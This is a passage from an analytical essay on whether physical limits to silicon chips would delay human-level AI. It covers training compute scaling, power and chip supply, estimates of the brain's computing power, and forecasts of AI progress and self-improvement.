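Silicon's physical limits directly affect only the second factor. Two of the others have already grown greatly, as two training runs mentioned in Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* show. In 2017, Google researchers trained the first transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on 8 GPUs for 12 hours. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on around 16,000 GPUs for about two months. Meta's run used around 2,000 times as many chips for about 120 times as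 long, not counting any improvement in the chips.

The share of the chips' maximum speed that is used has less room to grow, because it can't exceed 100%. Across the 22 models for which Epoch AI had estimates, it rose by a factor of only about 1.1 a year.

### How training splits across chips

In each step of training a neural network, the chips process a batch of text, work out how a small change to each parameter would have reduced the model's errors (the gradient), and then adjust all the parameters. Because the passages in a batch don't depend on each other, a thousand chips can each hold a copy of the model and process a thousandth of the batch, then average their gradients. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) gives the example of a model that takes a month to train on 10,000 GPUs and three days on 100,000.

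The largest models don't fit on one chip, so engineers also divide the model itself. They can give each group of chips a few of the model's layers, or split the arithmetic within a layer. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, they can put different parameters on different chips. Falcon-180B, for example, was trained on 4,096 GPUs. These held 64 copies of the model, each divided into 8 groups of layers, with 8 GPUs sharing each group.

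Some of the work has to happen in order. Each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, and within a step each layer needs the output of the one before. Amdahl's law gives the consequence. If a fraction s of a job can't be split, n chips finish it at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

times as fast as one chip. With s at 1%, a thousand chips are 91 times as fast as one, and no number of chips is more than 100 times as fast.

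Bigger batches reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point. A gradient is an estimate from a sample, like an opinion poll, and once the sample is large enough, more text hardly improves it. In the standard approximation, a step with batch size b makes

1 / (1 + b₀/b)

of the progress that an infinitely large batch would allow, where b₀ is called the critical batch size. A batch of exactly b₀ makes half the maximum progress. A batch ten times as large makes 91%, so ten times the computing buys only 1.8 times the progress per step.

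Communication is also an obstacle. To average the gradients, each copy of the model has to receive about two numbers per parameter in every step, however many copies there are. If a batch of 4 million tokens is split among 1,000 copies, each processes 4,000 tokens between exchanges, but with 100,000 copies, each processes only 40 tokens before exchanging the same amount of data.

### When moving data becomes the bottleneck

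Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, simulated three-month training runs and searched for the best way to split each one across chips. They found that large H100 clusters become much less efficient when a run exceeds about 2×10²⁸ operations. The threshold was slightly higher for the older A100, at 3×10²⁸, because the H100 improved arithmetic speed more than memory and network speed. If networks got faster while arithmetic speed stayed the same, the threshold would rise.

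Adding chips beyond that point still helps, but less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect the share of the chips' speed that is used to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips would do 4.6 to 5.6 times as much work.

Delays between chips set a harder limit. By a widely used rule, the Chinchilla scaling law, a model with N parameters should train on about 20N tokens, which takes 20N/B steps with batches of B tokens. Each step goes through every layer forwards and then backwards, with two multiplications per layer each way. Starting each multiplication and sharing its result takes a few microseconds, no matter how many chips divide the work. A run therefore lasts at least

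(20N / B) × 4 × number of layers × delay

With batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, each training step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so a three-month run can fit at most about 1.8 billion steps. That is enough to train a model with nearly 400 trillion parameters, which takes about 2×10³¹ operations, and adding chips doesn't raise this limit.

Both thresholds grow with the square of the batch size, and in 2024 there was little published research on how large batches can usefully get. Just before Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper came out, Zhang and colleagues published experiments in which the useful batch size grew faster than the paper assumed. When Epoch AI put Zhang and colleagues' rule into the model, the drop in efficiency moved from 2×10²⁸ operations to about 3×10³⁰. A rule from the Chinese company DeepSeek allows even larger batches and moves the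 drop to 3×10³³, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic. Because these estimates vary so widely, the 2×10²⁸ figure is weak evidence for a barrier at any particular date.

Better networks would also help. The simulated H100s had fast links only within groups of eight. Extending those links to the whole cluster raises the threshold to 4×10²⁹, and cutting every delay tenfold as well raises it to 5×10³¹. Nvidia already makes racks that connect 72 chips with fast links.

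### Ten gigawatts of H100s

Suppose that chips had stopped improving in 2022 and that a company ran 10 gigawatts of H100s for 100 days, using 30% of their top speed. At 1.4×10¹² FP16 operations per joule, they would perform

10¹⁰ W × (1.4×10¹² operations/J) × (8.64×10⁶ s) × 0.3 ≈ 3.6×10²⁸ operations

This would take about 14 million chips, and the 10 gigawatts cover only the chips themselves. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that each H100 needs about 1,700 watts instead of 700 when cooling, networking and other equipment are included. A data centre with 10 gigawatts in total could therefore hold 5.9 million H100s and perform 1.5×10²⁸ operations.

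That is still 30 times the largest training run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5×10²⁶ operations. Some secret runs were probably larger. The LessWrong discussion *My picture of the present in AI* includes an estimate of 1.3×10²⁷ operations for Anthropic's Mythos, assuming 200,000 H100s running in FP8 for three months at 40% of their top speed. In FP8 the 10-gigawatt data centre would do twice as many operations as in FP16, or 23 times the Mythos estimate.

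One company could realistically have ten gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier, and cites an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. However, the company would have to devote all ten gigawatts to one run. The 5.9 million chips would cost $177 billion at the 2023 price of $30,000 each.

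A halt in chip progress would also make longer training runs more attractive. Companies rarely train a model for more than six months, partly because newer chips would overtake the ones they are using. According to Epoch AI, longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but runs may stop getting longer after 2027. If chips stopped improving, companies would have less reason to stop lengthening runs, although better algorithms could still make a long run obsolete.

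Lockwood, who worked on training clusters at Microsoft, doubts that runs this large are worthwhile. Lockwood cites a huge model that OpenAI released in February 2025, priced at 15 times as much per token as its mainstream model, and shut down by July. In a couple of dozen recent training runs for which Lockwood had data, developers mostly trained moderately sized models for hours or days. But if the Mythos estimate is right, at least one leading company went back to very large runs soon afterwards. Even if Lockwood is right about training, companies can still use extra chips to run separate experiments or serve more users, neither of which requires millions of chips to work together.

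### Electricity, factories and waiting times

In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, which would lead to runs of 2×10²⁹ operations. It estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site (1 to 5 GW) | 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites (2 to 45 GW) | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
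| Production of AI chips | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Delays between chips | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that runs of 2×10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible, and that electric power would run short first.

This forecast depends partly on better chips. Epoch AI calculated that such a run would need about 6 gigawatts if chips became four times as energy-efficient by 2030, and about 24 if they did not improve. Its central estimate was that the best-supplied company could gather 8 gigawatts for one run, enough for about 7×10²⁸ operations without better chips. A halt in efficiency gains would therefore probably delay the largest run in the forecast, but 24 gigawatts is well within the upper estimate of 45.

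A company can spread a training run over several sites to draw on more than one region's electricity. Signals would take about 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre connecting data centres across the United States. Sharing the gradients would take two trips around the loop at each step, so a 300-day run could include 240 million steps. With batches of 60 million tokens, which OpenAI may have used for GPT-4, that is enough for a run of 6×10³¹ operations.

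**Chips and memory.** In 2024, high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor limited production more than the silicon did. Epoch AI estimated that the 2 million H100s expected that year would use only about 5% of TSMC's "5 nm" capacity. At that rate, the 14 million in the example would take about a third of a year's output. Manufacturers have since expanded quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Demand has also grown quickly, and the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

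Money can't remove every construction delay. A gas or solar plant takes less than two years to build, but connecting a new power plant to the US grid recently took five years on average, and a new transmission line takes about ten. Microsoft bought the site for its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in mid-2023, with completion planned for 2026. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will slow as AI companies move from renting existing chips to building data centres and expanding chip factories.

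### How the 2024 forecast has held up

More than two years later, training compute is roughly on the path Epoch AI described, and power and chip production are ahead of it. The table counts chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

| | Forecast for 2030 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 2×10²⁹ operations | 5×10²⁶ known, perhaps 1.3×10²⁷ |
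| AI chips worldwide | about 100 million needed | about 20 million sold by the end of 2025 |
| Largest single site | 1 to 5 GW | 1.1 GW by mid-2026 |
| Power for one company's largest run | about 8 GW | 1.9 GW for all of OpenAI's work at the end of 2025 |

Llama 3.1 405B took 4×10²⁵ operations to train. If training runs grew fourfold a year from that level, they would reach 1.1×10²⁷ operations by the end of 2026, which is close to the Mythos estimate and about twice the largest run that Epoch AI had confirmed.

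The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, so companies bought about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the stock will pass 100 million H100-equivalents during 2027, three years earlier than the forecast requires. But growth has slowed from about sixfold in 2023 and may still be slowing.

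Power is also growing faster than expected. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had already reached the bottom of the range for 2030 when SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee passed it to become the site with the most computing power. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

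Better chips account for part of this growth. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and performance per dollar has been rising by 49% a year. Together, these increases produce the 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power sold. If performance per dollar stopped improving but spending kept growing at the same rate, the amount of new computing power would double every 16 months instead of every nine.

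### How long can spending keep growing?

Spending can't grow by 70% a year forever, so Soft Machines' objection to relying on more chips will eventually apply. How soon it does depends on how much training costs now. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg puts the cost of the most expensive known training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's.

Take $500 million as a round figure, and world output as roughly $120 trillion a year. A run costing 3% of world output would cost $3.6 trillion, or 7,200 times as much:

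log₁₀ 7,200 ≈ 3.9

So the cost could rise tenfold almost four more times, which would take about seven years at the recent growth rate of 3.5-fold a year. With no improvement in chips or their use, a run of 5×10²⁶ operations could grow to about 3.6×10³⁰. The last two tenfold increases would be beyond Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's first threshold, so each would buy less than ten times the computing unless batches or networks had improved.

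This is probably too generous, because a $3.6 trillion run would use up a year of the industry's spending even if that spending more than tripled. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year, almost 1% of world output. If that spending rose to 3% of world output and a single run used a tenth of it, the run would cost $360 billion, or 720 times as much as today. That is 2.9 tenfold increases, or a little over five years of growth at the recent rate.

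Most of this room comes from giving a larger share of the world's chips to the largest runs. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies that start with a fifth of the total and grow fourfold a year while the world's supply triples would have about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the supply. For them to keep growing fourfold a year, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year, even if chips kept getting 49% more cost-effective each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $19 trillion by 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly sped up the whole economy.

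Borrowing can help for a while. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, and according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending at five of them was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Lenders have so far been willing to lend more. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom had partly guaranteed the debt for chips. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of that debt but wanted 8.5% on the part without a guarantee, evidently because they were less sure that Anthropic could pay on its own.

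Total computing power would keep growing even if spending stopped rising and chips stopped improving. At the 2.5-fold growth rate, companies will have bought about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, bringing the stock to 53 million. If they then bought the same number each year and retired none, the stock would nearly triple by the end of 2029. It would stop growing only when companies scrapped as many chips as they bought.

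## Would a silicon ceiling delay human-level AI?

A silicon ceiling would matter a great deal if human-level AI needed far more computing power than the largest data centres can supply, but very little if a few chips were enough. Most estimates put the human brain's computing power closer to that of a few chips. The main exception is a 2015 estimate by Tim Dettmers, which led him to conclude that human-level machines were unlikely this century.

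### Estimates of the brain's computing power

Moravec's 1998 estimate starts from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. The retina processes about a million points of an image ten times a second. A computer needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so by this estimate matching it takes 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

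Kurzweil counted connections instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second, and got 2×10¹⁶.

In 2020 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compared several estimation methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The "mechanistic" method estimates the computation needed to process the signals between neurons. These signals are brief electrical pulses called spikes, which pass from one neuron to another through junctions called synapses. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), by Steven Byrnes, gives Carlsmith's inputs as 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second through each, and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. Their product is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith concluded that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not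 enough to do what the brain does, and that more than 10²¹ is unlikely to be needed.

The table shows how many H100s would reach each figure at their top FP16 speed, and what their electricity would cost at 10 cents per kWh. It counts Moravec's instructions as floating-point operations.

| Estimate | Operations per second | H100s | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | under 1 cent |
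| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 7 cents |
| Kurzweil | 2×10¹⁶ | 20 | $1.40 |
| Dettmers | 1.1×10²¹ | 1.1 million | $76,000 |

If any of the first three is right, silicon has already passed the brain in raw speed, so a limit on further improvement would come too late to prevent human-level AI. If Dettmers is right, the limit matters, because even after the 200-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues think silicon has left, a machine that matched one brain would use about $370 of electricity per hour.

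### Dettmers's figure and Byrnes's reply

Dettmers (2015) argued that Kurzweil's method leaves out most of what a neuron does. A neuron receives its signals through branching fibres called dendrites, and these can produce spikes of their own before anything reaches the cell body. Dettmers therefore compared a single neuron to a small convolutional network, the kind of neural network that was then best at recognising images. The calculation was

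(8.6×10¹⁰ neurons) × (200 per second) × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 1.1×10²¹

The first bracket containing a 5 covers 10,000 synapses over five time steps, and the last covers 250 dendrite branches, also over five time steps. Dettmers called the result a lower bound because it leaves out learning, gene regulation and the brain's non-neuronal cells.

The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 5.8×10¹⁴ operations per second on a benchmark that Dettmers considered realistic, so it needed 21 doublings to reach his estimate for the brain. Doubling every 1.8 years would take until 2053, and doubling every three years would take until 2078. Dettmers thought a date after 2100 might be more accurate, because typical deep learning programs run much more slowly than the benchmark suggests and his brain estimate was only a lower bound. He also warned that growth might slow from about 2025, as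 transistors shrank to the size of a few atoms.

Byrnes, a physicist who studies brain-like AI, replied in 2021 that the formula multiplies things it should add. It includes a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a dendrite branch, although most synapses are nowhere near most branches. A program could calculate each synapse's effect on its own branch and then combine the branches. It could also keep a running record of the neuron's state instead of pairing every recent moment with every other, and skip synapses that haven't fired lately. Together these changes cut the figure by a factor of about 50,000, from 10²¹ to about 2×10¹⁶. Byrnes was arguing only that 10²¹ isn't a lower bound, and asked readers not to treat the smaller figure as a new estimate.

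The brain's energy use also counts against the idea that it performs 10²¹ operations per second. A reader commenting on Dettmers's essay raised the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough to erase at most 6.7×10²¹ bits per second, or about 6.7 bits for each of Dettmers's operations. Adding two 16-bit numbers and keeping only the 16-bit answer discards 16 bits, so the brain can't be doing 10²¹ ordinary additions of this kind per second. A computer might still need that many to imitate the brain, but only if the imitation is very inefficient.

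Even Dettmers's number now looks less distant. In FP16, about 270,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips would reach it at top speed, drawing roughly 0.6 gigawatts. At a more realistic 30% of top speed, it would take 900,000 chips and 2 gigawatts, nearly twice the power of the largest single site in mid-2026. This comparison somewhat favors the new chips, because Dettmers's benchmark was more demanding and used higher-precision numbers. But the 2078 date is hard to defend under any version of the comparison.

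### Why AI might need less than a brain, or more

A computer would not have to copy how the brain works to do what the brain does. Byrnes compares two ways of multiplying numbers on a laptop. The processor can multiply them directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes orders of magnitude more work. Simulating neurons may likewise take far more computation than doing the brain's work directly. Emulators of games consoles also need more computing power when they copy the hardware more closely. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz, and an emulator that reproduced it almost perfectly needed a 3-gigahertz PC. Cruder emulators played the same games on 25-megahertz machines.

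The requirement can be much lower for a single skill. In chess, a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can beat any human player, while even a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Scientific research presumably uses more of the human brain's capacity than chess does, but nobody knows how much more.

Byrnes thinks 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a conservative upper bound. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus in 2023 was 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than 3,000 times higher. That year, Byrnes gave 75% odds that a single gaming PC could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, once researchers had spent a few years improving the method. His estimate rests partly on intuition. He divides by a factor of perhaps 100 to allow for the difference between a direct program and a simulated neuron, and says he is doing so without justification.

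Human-level AI may also need more computation than the brain uses. The brain proves that some method achieves human-level intelligence with a certain amount of computation, but researchers may not find that method. The first doubt Byrnes lists about his own view is that researchers might miss an important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with much more computing power. The first human-level AI could then need far more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and later versions far less.

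Energy limits give a similarly loose answer. *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, a forum post, argues that the Landauer limit makes computation too expensive for AI to keep improving itself. The post puts the limit at about 10²² operations per euro, which happens to be close to Ho and colleagues' ceiling for silicon at 10 cents per kWh. But at that price, one euro would run a 10¹⁵ FLOP/s brain equivalent for almost four months. One reply points out that a 20-year-old's brain has used only about 3 MWh in total. The post's author answered that evolution had already done much of the work. That is a fair objection to using the 3 MWh figure to estimate training energy, but it doesn't show that an intelligent machine must be expensive to run.

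### Running a model and training it

The brain estimates apply to running an AI, but the largest expense today is training it. A language model needs about two operations per parameter to generate a token and six to train on one, so training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating one. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens could therefore generate about 60 trillion with the same number of operations, which would take one copy about 38,000 years at 50 tokens per second.

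Byrnes notes that raising an engineer to the age of 20 takes only about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work, whereas one estimate puts the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 6×10²³ operations in 20 years. OpenAI used about half that many to train GPT-3 in 2020, and xAI used about 800 times the brain's 20-year total for Grok 4. Training today's AI takes far more computation than raising a person, which suggests that its learning methods are much less efficient than the brain's.

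A limit on silicon would therefore affect training first. The chips that train a model can afterwards run many copies of it. If the run in the example took 100 days, the same cluster could then run about 140,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each, assuming it used its arithmetic circuits as efficiently as it did in training. In practice it would run fewer, because chips generating text spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory.

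### How forecasts include a hardware limit

The best-known forecast based on computing power is *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, basing several of her estimates on the brain. She then estimated when a developer could afford it, which depended on hardware prices, budgets and algorithms. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years before levelling off. Her median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

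In a forecast of this kind, a ceiling changes only the dates that come after chips reach it. Suppose the price of computation can fall only by a factor of 207, which is Ho and colleagues' limit on how much energy efficiency can improve over the H100 of 2022. If prices halve every two and a half years, they would reach that limit in 2041. A forecast of 2040 would not change. A forecast of 2050 would lose nine years of falling prices, and better algorithms would have to make up the missing factor of 12. That would take a little over two years if algorithms improve threefold a year, or nine years if they improve only twofold every two and a half years.

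A lower ceiling would start to matter sooner. With the wires expected in 2038 and a 0.5-volt supply, silicon might improve only 22-fold, and prices would level off around 2033. That would delay the 2050 forecast by about four years if algorithms improve quickly and about 17 if they improve slowly.

Recent growth has been much faster than Cotra's trends. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, estimates that computing power per dollar has grown 1.5-fold a year, investment 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Their product, "effective compute", has grown about 11-fold a year. The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow a thousandfold or a millionfold if some of these trends stopped.

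| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Thousandfold | Millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 11.3× | 2.9 years | 5.7 years |
| Spending and algorithms | 7.5× | 3.4 years | 6.9 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5× | 4.6 years | 9.2 years |
| Algorithms only | 3× | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| Algorithms only, at half the pace | 1.7× | 12.6 years | 25.2 years |

If spending and algorithmic progress keep up their pace, an immediate halt in hardware progress would delay a thousandfold increase by about six months and a millionfold increase by just over a year. If spending is flat, the delay would be longer but still under four years. It would be long only if algorithmic progress slowed as well, and whether that would happen is the main disagreement in recent work.

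### What slower growth in computing power would do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that algorithmic progress does slow down. It forecasts the "time horizon" of AI systems, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months.

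Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. In the second, algorithms improve only through experiments, so their progress depends on how many chips researchers have to experiment with. Since computing power and the time horizon both grew at steady rates, it follows that

growth of time horizon = constant × growth of computing power

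Halving one growth rate halves the other. As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which share the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, though somewhat more slowly for the largest models. They consider this result consistent with the theory but not decisive.

They then use OpenAI's projections, in which its spending grows more slowly from about 2028. In that forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half of the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend implies. These delays come from slower spending growth rather than physical limits, since the forecast assumes that chips keep getting cheaper at the same rate as before.

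Cheaper hardware has provided about 21% of the growth in training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. If a silicon ceiling ended that contribution, then by the same equation the time horizon would double every nine months instead of every seven, and going from one-hour tasks to one-month tasks would take about 14 months longer. This estimate is pessimistic because the model assumes that neither human nor AI researchers can make up for missing chips.

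*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines whether AI progress could speed itself up even with no new chips. In its model, AI can help AI research by doing a larger share of the tasks or by doing more work per chip on the tasks it already does. Taking on more tasks without doing more work per chip spreads a fixed number of chips across more and more tasks, while improving only the work per chip leaves progress limited by the tasks humans still do. Progress sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles what both kinds of improvement allow.

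The first kind passes this test comfortably, with an estimated return of 3.45 doublings. The second barely passes, with a return of 1.07, based on Tadepalli's estimates that the efficiency of running models rises about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grows 2.4-fold. Progress sustained itself in 49% of 200,000 simulations with varied inputs, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The model also includes only the chips that run AI researchers, and omits those needed for training and experiments, where Whitfill and colleagues expect the shortage.

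Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the speed of progress from whether it feeds on itself. An improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, some of that gain gets lost on the way to the next system, and further research becomes harder. Progress amplifies itself if

(gain in productivity × share that gets through) / (rate at which research gets harder) > 1

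In the simplest version, more computing power speeds everything up but doesn't change this ratio, and scarce infrastructure can limit what people deploy without stopping the feedback. A silicon ceiling would then slow AI down but wouldn't determine whether it can improve itself. However, Burtsev allows that a shortage of capacity for experiments could reduce the share that gets through. The scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts, so they can't establish how large that effect would be.

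### Algorithmic progress and its dependence on computing power

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same performance with fewer operations, through better network designs, better training data or a more sensible choice of model size. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three well-known estimates. In all three, the required computation halves every six to eight months, or falls by a factor of three to four a year.

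Other estimates vary far more. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2-fold to 6-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a fivefold estimate based on Meta's first Llama models, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 10. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only about 1.6-fold when the amount of data and model size stay fixed.

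Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The highest figure, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is based on the models that used the least compute to match each level of performance an earlier model had reached. It includes improvements made after the main training run. It measures how quickly others can catch up, which is easier than getting further ahead with the same number of chips.

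In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released up to March 2025. The compute that major developers needed to reach a fairly low score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold. At the top of the ranking, however, training compute explained 80% to 90% of performance, and industry-wide progress over the period was worth only a factor of 7.5. They conclude that progress at the frontier may slow significantly if computing power grows more slowly.

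Their comparison probably overstates the role of computing power. It starts from Meta's Llama 2 70B as the best model of its period, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4, which was stronger and took far more computation to train. As a result, the leading models' training compute appears to rise about 5,000-fold in under two years, much faster than Epoch AI's figure of fivefold a year. The data also end before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026.

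**Gains that grow with scale.** Better algorithms may not help equally at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern features from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most features reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten.

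The transformer was different because its advantage grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that it needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time, to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. When they extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, again measured logarithmically. Without increases in training compute, developers would have seen very little of these gains.

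The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the 88% depends on extending a trend by many orders of magnitude. But other work points in the same direction. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that, for a fixed, very small training run of 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency has doubled about every 13 months instead of every eight, and that almost all of that gain came from the transformer. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, found that the largest past advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and test.

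Epoch AI leaves open what this means for AI that improves itself. Some earlier analyses used rates of software progress that were too low, and correcting them makes runaway self-improvement seem more likely. The need for scale makes it seem less likely, but the evidence for that need is shaky, and automated researchers might find ways around it.

Algorithms could still replace the gains from better chips, which are smaller. Even the low estimate of algorithmic progress, 1.6-fold a year, slightly exceeds the 1.5-fold that better chips provide. If algorithmic improvements depend on ever larger training runs, developers can keep enlarging those runs by buying more chips. The problem would be serious if chips stopped improving and spending stopped growing at about the same time. Training runs would then stay the same size, and the algorithmic improvements that depend on scale would stop too.

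### What AI could do on silicon by December 2026

By the end of 2026, AI running on silicon chips was doing work that had recently required leading experts. Genewein and colleagues list several examples. An OpenAI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. AI also produced a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' advantage. It translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel.

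The speed of AI progress surprised forecasters who follow the field closely. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a forecaster at METR reviewed predictions for 2026 made on 14 January. By February, those about software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

Dettmers's hardware predictions were more accurate than the conclusions he drew from them. About five years after the 2015 essay, he wrote in an online comment that human-level AI would be "physically impossible with classical computers". He expected chips to hit hard physical limits within a couple of years. He thought another 100-fold gain was realistic, with a further 10- to 100-fold gain from networks that spread better across many chips. Training compute grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and Grok 4, within that range. But he also predicted that models "will not improve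 much further", and they have since improved greatly.

He made the same mistake in his 2015 essay. He described looking at an unfamiliar plant and judging how much water and sun it needed, and wrote that deep learning would not be able to do this for quite some time. Chatbots that accept photographs could do it by 2023, long before any computer reached 10²¹ operations per second.

In the comment, Dettmers defined human-level AI more strictly, as a system that doesn't make "silly" mistakes a competent person would avoid. He said he would largely agree with a much more optimistic forecaster if the system only had to solve problems better than people on average. Today's AI still makes silly mistakes, so his prediction has not failed. But under this definition it is a claim about reliability, and nobody has shown that reliability requires 10²¹ operations per second.

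### Forecasts that still put it decades away

Many forecasters still expect a long wait. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent prediction records.

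A survey of AI researchers also has a median of 2047, but for machines that outperform people at every task. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted largely by language models, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) contrast this date with forecasts based on computing power, which mostly point to the 2030s. They note that the same survey's median for the full automation of labour is 2116, and that rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. If fear of a silicon ceiling were the main reason for late dates, wording should not matter so much.

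Both 2047 and 2050 come after the date when chips might reach their energy limit, so a ceiling could contribute to forecasts like these, but the medians alone aren't enough to tell whether it does. The questions set a very high bar, and there are good reasons for late answers that have nothing to do with transistors, such as the need for reliability. METR (2026) points out that a long time horizon at 50% success doesn't mean people can hand over tasks of that length, because some jobs are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

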